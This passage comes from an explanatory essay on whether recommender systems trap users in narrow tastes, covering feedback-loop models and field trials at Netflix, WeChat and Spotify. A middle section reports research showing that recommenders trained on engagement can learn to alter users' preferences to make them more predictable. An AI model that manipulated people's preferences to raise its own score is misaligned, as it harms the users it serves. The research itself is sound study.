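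Anyone who says a user is at a local preference maximum needs to specify what they are measuring, which changes count as small, and who could make those changes. Whether the claim is true can depend on these details, even for one listener choosing between two genres.

### Folk and jazz

Imagine that Ruth also has a music app, which offers only folk and jazz. She enjoys every folk song at 6 out of 10. Her first jazz song would give her only 3, but each one she hears adds half a point to the next, until jazz reaches 8 after ten songs and stays there.

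The app always plays whichever genre Ruth will enjoy more at that moment. It compares 6 for folk with 3 for jazz and plays folk. Playing folk leaves the comparison unchanged, so the next song is folk too. Ruth never hears any jazz, even though the app correctly predicts what she would enjoy next.

| Songs played | Total enjoyment, folk only | Total enjoyment, jazz only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
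| 10 | 60 | 52.5 |
| 13 | 78 | 76.5 |
| 14 | 84 | 84.5 |
| 100 | 600 | 772.5 |

Replacing folk songs with jazz doesn't improve Ruth's feed until the fourteenth song. The folk feed is therefore a local maximum if the app can change at most 13 songs at a time, but the app can escape it if it can change 14. Ruth could also escape by herself, for instance by playing two jazz albums because a friend insisted.

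Whether there is a better choice than folk also depends on what the app measures. If it counts only Ruth's enjoyment of the next song, folk is the best choice. If it counts listening time and she never skips a song, the two genres tie and switching wouldn't improve the result. Folk is a local maximum with a better option beyond it only if the app measures her enjoyment over a longer period.

This feed is stuck because jazz takes time to like. A feed can also get stuck because the system underestimates how much the user already likes something, or because its predictions shape the behaviour that confirms them.

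### Low estimates that stay low

Ruth's video app kept its mistaken estimate for pottery because it stopped showing her pottery. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after a cat Mark Twain described that sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. A learner that repeats whatever worked will soon correct an overestimate, because it keeps trying the option, but it can't correct an underestimate once it stops trying the option. This biases the learner against new options and risky ones, whose early results may be misleadingly bad.

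The bias remains even if the learner only cuts back on a disappointing option, as Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved. To see why, say that Ruth would finish half of all pottery videos. The app shows her one. If she finishes it, the app shows her three more, and if she doesn't, it shows her one more. Its estimate is the share she finished:

- After a good start, the estimate averages (1 + 1.5)/4, or 62.5%.
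- After a bad start, it averages (0 + 0.5)/2, or 25%.

Although good and bad starts are equally likely, the app's estimate averages about 44%, below the true rate of 50%. The app collects less data after a bad start, so that start has more weight in the estimate.

Methods designed to explore have the same problem. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that the average of an option's past results tends to be too low under common selection methods. It simulates Thompson sampling and a version of UCB, two of the kinds of algorithm that Jiang and colleagues used in their simulated recommender. But the error shrinks if the system keeps trying the option.

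According to Denrell and March, the bias also weakens when the learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. A music app that learns in one of these ways might therefore recommend jazz again after it had stopped.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

More data helps less when the system's predictions are already right for the behaviour they produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence their own outcomes, and distinguish two ways in which a model can be the best one:

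- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would predict better on the data that appear when this one is in use. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data that appear when that model is in use.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same arithmetic can describe Ruth. Left alone, she would finish 60% of cooking videos and 40% of train videos. The app's prediction raises her completion rate by two points for every ten points it is above 50%, and lowers it by two for every ten points below. If the app predicts 60% for cooking, she finishes 62%. After retraining, it predicts 62% and she finishes 62.4%. The process settles at 62.5%, where the prediction is exactly right, so this model is stable.

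The optimal model predicts 66.7%. Ruth then finishes 63.3% of cooking videos, so the prediction is more than three points too high. But the average squared error per video falls slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333, because the higher prediction makes her behaviour more predictable. In general, suppose her natural rate is *μ* above one half, and a fraction *ε* of the prediction's distance above one half is added to that rate. The stable prediction is then *μ*/(1 − *ε*) above one half, and the optimal one is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*) above it.

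Both definitions concern prediction error, so a model can meet either one without being good for Ruth. A music app that plays only folk correctly predicts 6 for folk and 3 for jazz. An app that has played jazz for a month correctly predicts 6 for folk and 8 for jazz. Both are stable, since retraining would change neither app, but Ruth is happier with the second.

You also can't tell from the folk app's records what the app is missing. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that can't be shown to be suboptimal using its own data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review, explains that optimality is harder to certify because the available data generally don't show how another model would perform once in use. There can be several stable points, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. Many systems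 will end up at one of them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that this happens with any online learning method whose average error comes to match that of the best fixed model in hindsight. It gives recommenders as an example of a system that retrains on data its earlier models influenced.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable point lies close to the optimum if small changes to the model cause only small changes in behaviour and the error measure has a single, steep-sided minimum. This is reassuring when people barely react to predictions, but less so when a taste can grow from 3 to 8.

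### Knight's model of familiarity

Samsun Knight, who studies quantitative marketing at the University of Toronto, published a model in 2026 that combines slow-forming tastes with self-confirming predictions. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that liking in the model rises with familiarity and then falls, as Berlyne described. Engagement is therefore an ambiguous measure of quality, because a listener may skip a song because it is bad or because she hasn't heard enough of its style, and may play another because it is good or because it is familiar.

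The model's curator chooses what people hear and tries to maximise engagement. It can go wrong in two ways:

- **It mistakes familiarity for quality.** This curator treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignores the effect of its own past choices. It reaches what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are accurate as long as it goes on behaving the same way.
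- **It looks only at the short term.** This curator understands familiarity perfectly, but it judges each choice over a period too short for a taste to develop. It explores too little, like the music app that can't look 14 songs ahead.

Dolan reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (2026) that the mistaken curator eventually stops exploring. In a pattern called straddling, it plays a good item until the listener is sick of it, and plays a poor one just often enough to confirm that it is poor. It never learns that she would enjoy the good item again after a break.

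Knight's most surprising result is that prediction errors can make listeners better off. The folk and jazz example shows part of the reason. Suppose that, at regular intervals, the app mistakenly plays the genre Ruth would enjoy less. Each mistake at first reduces her enjoyment, but after seven of them she enjoys jazz more than folk, and from then on the app plays jazz except when it makes a mistake.

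| Mistakes | Average enjoyment over 1,000 songs |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Every hundredth song | 6.6 |
| Every tenth song | 7.7 |
| Every second song | 7.0 |

Knight likewise finds that listeners do best with a moderate amount of error, and in his model errors also give listeners a break from overplayed items. In the table, Ruth's liking for jazz never fades. If it faded between hearings, one jazz song in a hundred might never be enough.

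Knight illustrates this with a thought experiment about hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in 1973. He imagines that an algorithm controlled all music discovery in 1978. It recommends some early hip-hop to listeners used to disco and funk, gets little engagement and stops promoting it before they have heard enough to like it. In reality, hip-hop took about two decades to become the best-selling genre in America.

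The story shows how an accurate prediction could stifle a genre, but it isn't evidence that one would have stifled hip-hop. A personalised system might have found the teenagers who loved hip-hop immediately and kept playing it to them. People also discover music through friends and institutions, and Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) consider those influences together with algorithms in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*. Human gatekeepers didn't do especially well either. By Knight's account, black radio stations avoided hip-hop for years after it had a hit.

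Knight tested his model with mathematical proofs and 1,000 simulation runs, without human participants. His argument also depends on platforms evaluating changes over much shorter periods than tastes take to form. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) supports that premise. It reports on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms and four universities said a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Platforms then estimate the long-run effect from the short-run one.

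The participants mostly thought this extrapolation gets the direction right. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The known exceptions include changes to content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Knight has this kind of effect in mind, but he expects tastes to change over years rather than months.

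### Not knowing what one likes

Ruth's liking for jazz didn't exist until she had heard some. She might also already like something without knowing it. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose tastes never change but who has to discover them through experience. A company decides which combinations of goods the consumer experiences. After each one, she compares the pleasure she got with what she expected and revises her estimate of what each good is worth to her.

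More experience doesn't always teach Ruth more. Suppose she thinks cooking videos are worth 6 to her and pottery videos 4, when both are worth 5. A session with one of each gives her a total of 10, apart from random variation. That is the total she expected, so she never learns that she has undervalued pottery. A session with pottery alone would reveal the error. In the model, experiencing goods one at a time is the best way to learn.

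A feed shows one video at a time, but Della Lena and colleagues also count a product with several attributes as a bundle. If all of Ruth's cooking videos have cheerful presenters, she can't tell whether she likes the food or the cheerfulness. She would learn very little about this from another video of a cheerful cook, but a video of a gloomy cook or a cheerful potter would help her separate the two.

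They proved that a company can exploit this without knowing anyone's tastes. The consumer learns most slowly when the company keeps offering bundles of the goods she already meets most often, in their usual combinations. She learns fastest, at least in the short run, when new bundles break up those combinations. A recommender that favours popular items could therefore slow people in discovering their own tastes, even if nobody designed it to. These results are mathematical and assume a consumer who does her statistics correctly. Real people may learn less efficiently, or may decide after one dull video that they dislike a subject such as pottery.

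### What a system gains by planning ahead

A recommender that could plan 14 songs ahead would play jazz for Ruth, and she would be glad. Planning further ahead might therefore help a recommender escape a local maximum, but it has two problems.

A recommender system may have to commit to a course before it is clear which one will bring the most reward. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022), Agarwal and Brown study users whose choices depend on what they chose before. They prove that no algorithm can always match the best fixed plan for choosing menus, even when given the exact rule for how users' preferences respond to their history. In the case they construct, a system can get the later rewards only if it takes an irreversible course early.

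The other problem is that a system can improve its results by changing the user as well as by serving her better. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by making people's preferences more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. Such an algorithm scores teaching Ruth to love jazz and teaching her to love outrage equally if both bring in the same number of clicks.

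Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can score better either by making better predictions or by altering its users so that they are easier to predict. They say an incentive is present when some behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is hidden if the learning method would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if the method would.

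Krueger and colleagues showed that making a system short-sighted does not reliably hide the incentive to change users, even though such changes can benefit the system only later. They built a simple game in which cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point on the next turn. A learner that considers only the current turn should never cooperate, and the basic learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner was still training on the current turn alone.

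Platforms may have something similar unintentionally. If engineers train each model to predict the next click but keep the versions that bring users back most often, they select for effects that no model was trained to produce.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it more accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Some drift was certain because the simulation always increased a user's interest in the topic of the top article, so the experiment shows only that a training method can increase drift where drift already occurs. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier actions, largely removed the problem in the games but failed in the news simulation.

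### Measuring an unwanted change

Russell has also proposed, with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, a way to detect such changes before a company releases a recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new system, then compare the predicted change with changes they consider safe.

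The researchers use two standards of safety. One is the user's starting preferences. The other is what her preferences would become if she saw random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. For each, they ask how much she would have valued the items she chose if she had held those preferences instead of the ones the recommender gave her.

They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. The users' tastes began near 130°, but their choices were less random in some other parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement there. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement moved most users into one of those parts. A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

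| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with both standards added to its goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but it chose items that users with their original tastes would have found worthless. Adding the two standards to its goal reversed this but reduced its engagement by about 30%. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports another simulation in which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm also learned to change users' content preferences.

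The measure can score a good change as a bad one. If an app taught Ruth to like jazz, she would get 772.5 points over 100 songs, judged by the tastes she ends up with. Judged by her starting tastes, she would get only 300, compared with 600 for folk. The random feed is a fairer standard here, because it would play jazz half the time and so teach her to like it too. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed, so they combine the standards. They accept that the method will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

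Their result also depends on their choice of a test setting in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to change users. They write that not every real setting will be like this, and that nobody has yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### What deployed systems optimise in 2026

There is little public evidence that a deployed recommender has learned to change people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy. Learning to do this may be hard, because tastes change slowly and for many reasons. Showing people what they already like works immediately, so a learning algorithm would receive a strong signal about that strategy and only a faint one about changing tastes.

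Companies now train recommenders for more than the next click. Carroll and colleagues point to reinforcement learning at YouTube and Meta that improved real-world performance. But reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily optimize for long-term outcomes. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, uses it to update its search suggestions every day, and the reward described in *AIGQ* (2026) is the click-through rate.

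Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) write in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that taking a longer view is difficult because return visits are sparse, delayed and hard to credit to any one recommendation. They looked instead for behaviour within a session that predicts whether an occasional user will become a regular one. Saving images and following a chain of related ones, which they call a "rabbit hole", were good signs. Brief contact with many categories was a bad sign after they adjusted for how much people had seen, but deep engagement across different categories was a good one. Pinterest now rewards its models for recommendations that lead to some of these behaviours on its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

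This gives Pinterest's system a goal beyond the next click without making it plan years ahead. It could still favour users with deep interests, whether they already had those interests or acquired them from the feed.

In tests of recommender systems, "long-term" often means about a week. *SWIM* (2026) reports that seven-day retention, its indicator of long-term benefit, rose by 0.048% in a seven-day test on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports 0.19% more users still active on the seventh day in a seven-day test on the video app Kwai in Brazil. The job-matching site Wantedly Visit ran a four-week test in late 2025 that compared recommendations aimed at keeping users with those aimed at producing the most matches. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes it as among the first such comparisons on a real two-sided matching platform.

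Knight thinks a taste takes years to form, and none of these goals covers that long a period, so the systems could still get stuck in the way he describes. The retention figures also don't rule out the change that Russell fears. Users may come back more often because the recommendations suit them better, or because their tastes have shifted towards what the app supplies, and both would count as a success in the test.

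## Whether recommendations narrow what people consume

If a feed turns a weak interest into a fixed one, a user's choices should become less varied over time. Researchers have looked for this in the records of streaming, news and shopping services, some with millions of users, and their results conflict. This is partly because "variety" can mean the variety of one person's choices or of a whole population's. Nearly all of the results concern what people consume, so even a clear fall in variety would not show that anyone's preferences had narrowed.

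### How researchers measure variety

The simplest way to measure variety is to count categories. Suppose Ruth watches ten videos in each of two weeks. In the first week, four are about cooking, three about trains and three about pottery. In the second, eight are about cooking, one about trains and one about pottery. The count is three both times, although her viewing was much narrower in the second week.

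Shannon entropy also reflects how evenly she divides her viewing. It multiplies each category's share, *p*, by the natural logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

- First week: −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 1.09
- Second week: −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64

Raising *e* to the power of the entropy converts it into a number of categories. Ruth's viewing was as varied as if she had watched 3.0 categories equally in the first week and 1.9 in the second. If she watched only cooking, her entropy would be zero.

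Entropy depends on how narrow the categories are. Ten videos about ten national cuisines score zero if they all count as cooking, and 2.3 if each cuisine is its own category. Entropy also depends on how much a person watches. Someone who watches only one video, which belongs to one category, scores zero however broad her tastes are.

Researchers often compare what two people have consumed using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both have consumed by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If Ruth has watched videos A, B and C and her friend has watched B, C and D, they have both watched two of the four videos, so their index is 0.5.

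Other measures describe a whole service. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index squares each title's share of all plays and adds the results, so it rises when a few hits account for a larger share of plays. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every title gets the same number of plays and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of them.

The variety of items each person consumes can rise while the variety across the population falls. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, illustrates this with four users and four items. At first each user plays a different item, and then a recommender leads all of them to play both A and B. The first two rows below show these two stages, and the third adds another possibility.

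| What the four users play | Items per person | Items across the group | Jaccard index for any two users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D respectively | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B each | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All four items each | 4 | 4 | 1 |

For someone concerned about identity cascades, moving from the third row to the first would be the more worrying change. Each person goes from consuming four items to consuming one, and no two people consume the same item. But the service as a whole still delivers four items in equal amounts, so the change would not show up in its overall figures.

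### A better recommender at Netflix

The newest large trial found slightly more variety with an improved recommender, both per person and across the service. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. Some kept the recommender as it was at the start. The others received every improvement engineers released during the trial, such as new ranking models and new weights for plays and thumbs-up ratings.

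People with the improving recommender watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles. They had only 0.62% more plays in total, counting each episode of a series separately. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Recommendations and plays both shifted away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards the rest of the top half. The least popular half gained very little.

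Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit when it can't identify what a user would like best. If 30% of users would most enjoy a moderately popular title, and the system identifies half of them, it recommends such titles to 15% of all users and hits to the other 15%. If better software identifies 60% of the group, the share of all users who are recommended such titles rises to 18%. Obscure titles gain less because they have too few viewers for the system to learn who would like them.

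Better software can therefore weaken the pull towards majority taste that Mansoury and colleagues found in their simulation. Whether it also keeps a single person's interests broad is less clear, because Ruth could play more titles than before and still watch only cooking shows. Everyone in the trial received recommendations, so it compares a good recommender with a slightly better one. All six researchers worked at Netflix.

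*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) compares Netflix's recommender with much cruder ones, using a statistical model built from the choices of two million users to estimate what people would watch under each. Recommending only what is popular would reduce engagement by 12%, and matrix factorization, which Netflix relied on about ten years earlier, would reduce it by 4%. Both would make viewing much less varied. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% but hardly increase variety.

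The random case is a useful benchmark because a system that strongly narrowed what people watched should produce much less variety than random selection. However, these results are estimates from a model. The model agreed fairly well with a separate experiment on which titles people switch between (a correlation of 0.86), but nobody tested a random homepage on real users for months. As in the main trial, variety here means the spread of viewing across Netflix's catalogue, which can stay wide even if each person watches a narrower range of titles.

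### Articles chosen by an algorithm or by friends

Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, report a two-week trial in January 2022 with 2,141,267 users of Top Stories, a channel of articles in the messaging app WeChat. One third received articles picked by an algorithm. The rest received articles shared by their contacts, and half of this group could see which contacts had endorsed each article.

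WeChat sorts articles into 60 topics. Huang and colleagues counted an article as new to a user if she hadn't clicked on anything on its topic in the previous month. Among the articles shown to users, those from contacts were about 1.3% more likely to be new than those from the algorithm. But among the articles users clicked on, those in the algorithm's group were 2.8% more likely to be new than those in the group that saw contacts' articles without names.

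The likely reason is that the algorithm was better at predicting which unfamiliar topics would appeal to a given person. An uncle may share an article on a subject that is new to his niece but doesn't interest her.

Across the trial, the odds that users clicked on an article were about half as high if its topic was new to them. The algorithm weakened this tendency but didn't remove it. A preference for familiar topics can therefore narrow what people read even when the feed is mixed, and a recommender that responds to their clicks may then narrow what it shows them later.

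Most of the 60 topics would have counted as "new" to a typical user in this trial, because users had clicked on an average of only 12.5 articles in the previous month. The comparison was with friends' choices, so the result doesn't show that people clicked on a wider range of topics than they would have found by searching or browsing.

### Podcasts on Spotify

The trial that most directly measured the variety in each person's consumption found that personalisation reduced it. In April and May 2019, Spotify tested podcast suggestions on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, a shelf labelled "Podcasts to Try" appeared near the top of their home screen.

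For 405,401 of these users, a neural network filled the shelf with ten podcasts based on their music history and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. Holtz and colleagues then compared what the two groups played across Spotify's 13 podcast categories.

| Outcome | Popular suggestions | Personalised suggestions | Change |
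|---|---|---|---|
| Users who played any podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36% |
| Podcast streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.9% |
| Average entropy among those who played any | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.5% |
| Difference between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6% |

The last measure compares each listener's mix of categories with her group's average mix, and is zero if everyone has the same mix. Personalisation made each listener's choices less varied and made listeners less like one another.

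The personalised shelf attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing, which complicates the entropy comparison. These people may differ from other listeners, perhaps by having one strong interest that the neural network could identify. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf. Entropy in this group fell by 11.3%, almost the same as in the original comparison. This estimate assumes that age, gender and the age of the account capture the relevant differences between listeners.

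Entropy rises by 21% if the calculation includes everyone in the trial, because users who play no podcasts score zero and personalisation reduced their number. Someone could therefore report from the same data that personalisation increased variety. The figure for people who would have listened anyway is more relevant to whether recommendations narrow what people consume.

The fall in entropy is also hard to interpret because people played so little. Dividing streams by listeners gives about 1.6 streams per listener with popular suggestions and 1.5 with personalised ones. The number of categories attached to each podcast therefore strongly affects a listener's entropy. Spotify split a play evenly among a podcast's categories, so one play of *World's Best Parents*, which had four, gave a listener an entropy of 1.39, while one play of a podcast with a single category gave zero. Holtz and colleagues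 acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from people playing podcasts with fewer categories.

Some of the effect appeared outside the home screen. In the personalised group, entropy was 17.7% lower for podcasts played from the home screen and 3.3% lower for podcasts played from search, the library and other parts of the app. The shelf may have influenced what people looked for on their own. People may also have used their library to return to a podcast they had found on the shelf.

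The trial tested personalisation but not a full feedback loop. Spotify chose the ten podcasts from data collected before the trial and never updated them. It also hid the shelf as soon as a user played or followed any podcast, so a first choice could not influence later suggestions there. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the trial ended, and some disappeared. By contrast, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video trial in which the recommender kept learning from people's responses to a temporary campaign, and usage stayed higher for weeks.

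Holtz and colleagues cite one other field experiment with a similar result. Claussen and colleagues (2019) found that personalisation on a news website made individual readers' consumption less diverse, including in sections that were not personalised.

### Shopping, music and film histories

An experiment at a large North American online retailer had the opposite result on both measures. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) compared shoppers who saw "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations with shoppers who saw none, covering 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. According to Holtz and colleagues' summary, the recommendations left each shopper's variety unchanged or increased it, but made sales across the store more concentrated.

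Wharton's *Funded Phd Research* also reports that niche products sold more than before but lost market share. This can happen when sales of popular products grow faster. If a niche teapot's sales rise from 10 to 12 while a bestselling teapot's rise from 100 to 150, the niche teapot's share of their combined sales falls from 9% to 7%. Recommendation lists based on what people had bought concentrated sales more than lists based on what they had viewed.

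Observational histories cover longer periods than these trials, but they can't separate a recommender's effect from the habits of its heaviest users. Holtz and colleagues describe an analysis of Spotify listening by Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020). Listening was more diverse when users directed it themselves than when algorithms did, and users who diversified their listening over time did so by moving away from algorithmic listening. Users with diverse listening were also less likely to leave the service and more likely to start paying for it.

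These patterns fit the idea that algorithms narrow consumption, but also that people turn to algorithms when they want something narrow. Someone might play an automatic playlist of quiet piano music for hours while she works, then explore widely at the weekend, when she chooses every album herself.

Tien Nguyen and colleagues (2014) used the histories of MovieLens users to compare those who followed the service's recommendations with those who ignored them. The recommended films became slightly more alike over time, but viewing narrowed less among users who followed the recommendations than among those who didn't. A person's viewing can therefore narrow for reasons other than the recommender, such as running out of well-known films in other genres. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily attribute this narrowing to the software. The comparison is imperfect, however, because users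 chose whether to follow the recommendations, and the more adventurous may have been more willing to do so.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials tested recommenders against different alternatives, which explains much of the disagreement about variety across people.

| Trial | Alternative to the recommender | Each person's consumption | Consumption across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | An older version of the same recommender | More titles | Less concentrated on hits |
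| Huang and colleagues | Articles shared by contacts | More clicks on new topics | Not measured |
| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts popular in the user's group | Less varied categories | Listeners less alike |
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | As varied or more so | More concentrated on bestsellers |

In Spotify's comparison group, everyone of the same age group, gender and country saw the same list of hits. Almost any personalised list would make people's listening less alike than that. The retailer's comparison group saw no list and presumably found products by searching and browsing. Adding a list based on common purchases gave each shopper more ideas, many of them shared with other shoppers.

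Holtz and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference, that they measured categories while most earlier research measured the concentration of sales. This can't be the whole explanation, because their result is still the opposite of Lee and Hosanagar's when the measures are alike. In an appendix, they report that the Gini coefficient for listening among the 1,000 most popular podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642 with personalisation, meaning that listening became less concentrated.

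The difference in units matters more for individual variety. A shopper who buys a tent, a sleeping bag and a camping stove has bought three products instead of one, but they might all belong to the same category. "Also bought" lists encourage this kind of purchase. The number of products each person buys can therefore rise while the number of categories falls, and the same applies to titles on Netflix.

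The trials also differed in their users. Spotify's users were trying podcasts for the first time, so the system had to guess their interests from music. Netflix and WeChat already had records of what many of their users chose on the same service. A recommender may narrow a newcomer's first choices to the safest guess, then suggest a wider range as it learns more about her. The trials can't test this because none of them followed newcomers like Ruth from their first choice through months of updated recommendations.

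### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Simulations can run the feedback loop for longer, but they use invented behaviour. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* starts with real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. It then simulates two years of further choices with each of eight recommenders, retraining the recommender every month.

The simulations also varied in how often users followed recommendations, from never to always. When a user followed one, she picked from a list of 20 items, favouring those with higher scores. Otherwise, she picked from a set of options that didn't depend on the recommender.

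At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations had generally divided their consumption more evenly among items. The difference was large for music and small for shopping. With one of the recommenders, Last.fm users' listening became more even mainly because they spread their plays over artists they already listened to, rather than because they discovered new ones.

The researchers followed each simulation month by month and found that individual consumption became less even over time with all eight recommenders, even though comparing these end points makes recommendations seem to increase variety. Users who relied heavily on recommendations started with more even consumption, but theirs also became less even. The researchers conclude that the feedback loop gradually reduces individual variety.

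That conclusion needs qualifying, because consumption also narrowed when users never followed a recommendation. The recommender can't have caused the narrowing in that case.

The rule for independent choices is a likely cause of the narrowing. It draws 40% of a user's options from the most popular items overall, 40% from the items she has consumed most, and 20% at random from items she has never tried. These options are updated every month, so an item she happens to buy twice in January is more likely to be among her options in February, much like reinforcement in an urn model. Every simulation where users chose independently used this rule, so readers can't tell how much of the narrowing there comes from it.

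The rule can't explain everything, however. Consumption also became more uneven when users followed every recommendation and so made no independent choices. Either the retrained recommender narrowed what they consumed, or the measure tends to rise as histories get longer.

The measure could well have contributed to the reported decline. It is the Gini coefficient of how often a user has consumed each item in her history. A shopper who alternates between coffee and a product she has never tried will, after four purchases, have bought coffee twice and two other things once each, which gives a coefficient of 0.17. After 40 purchases, she will have bought coffee 20 times and 20 other things once each, which gives 0.45. By this measure her consumption has become much less even, although her habits haven't changed and she has tried ten times as many new products. If the simulation counts purchases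 over a user's whole history, as the paper's definition implies, some of the reported decline may come from longer histories rather than changed habits.

The effects across people are easier to attribute to the recommender because, on Amazon, they grew as people used recommendations more. With one method, the Gini coefficient for sales across all items was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did. In that simulation, for example, coffee sold 36% more when users followed 80% of recommendations than when they followed 20%, while sales of an electrical outlet fell by 86%. With three of the eight methods, the overlap between users' purchases was more than twice as high when everyone always followed recommendations as when nobody did. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%.

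Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) found a similar effect of retraining in an earlier simulation, reported in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They gave 100 simulated users fixed preferences and compared several recommenders with an ideal one that knew those preferences exactly. When a recommender trained only once, similar users briefly consumed more of the same items than they would have with ideal recommendations, but the excess faded. When it retrained at every step on the choices it had influenced, the excess kept growing without making users better off. Because the users' preferences were fixed, this result shows that consumption can converge without any change in what people want.

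### When the list is more varied than the clicks

Both the system and the user select articles in the feedback loop. Park's audit of a mobile news app measured the variety of the articles the system listed and of those people clicked on, and found that the clicks were less varied. Across all users, entropy as a share of its maximum was 0.835 for listed articles and 0.540 for clicks. The largest category made up 37% of listed articles and 69% of clicks.

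People's clicks covered a narrower range than the fairly varied list they were shown, but the difference may be due to sample size. The logs contain more than five times as many listed articles as clicks, and small samples tend to miss rare categories. If Ruth sees 50 articles from ten categories and clicks on three, her clicks can cover at most three categories, even if she picks at random.

Park corrected for this by repeatedly drawing a random sample of each user's listed articles, equal in size to that user's number of clicks. The average gap in entropy then fell to 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and 0.010 among those with at least ten, so most of the apparent narrowing came from comparing a large sample with a small one.

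A smaller difference remained by another measure. Among 251 users with enough data for a closer comparison, the largest category's share was 6.9 percentage points higher among clicks than in an equally large sample of listed articles. Users' tastes or the app's layout could explain this. About 65% of all clicks came from headline sections, which promote certain stories whether or not they are on a user's recommendation list.

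## Whether the effects outlast the recommendations

Most of the trials on variety measured what people consumed while the recommendations were still running. To test for lock-in, researchers have to remove the recommendations and check whether the effects persist.

### Switching a recommender on and then off

An ideal test would start by letting people like Ruth choose freely from a wide range of videos, with no recommender. A random half would then spend several months with a feed that learns from their behaviour, and the other half with a feed that doesn't. The second group is necessary because tastes also change without a recommender. The researchers would then repeat the free choice with everyone, switch the learning feed off, and repeat it again weeks and months later. If the two groups still differed long after the learning feed had gone, its effect would have lasted.

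This is slow and expensive, so researchers usually run only half of it, either switching a feed on for people who weren't using it or switching it off for people who were. Suppose that people who have never had a learning feed choose cooking videos 10% of the time, and that such a feed raises this to 25% if it has any effect. Each cell below shows this percentage first for people who switch, then for similar people who don't.

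| Effect of the feed | Switching it on for new users | Switching it off for long-time users |
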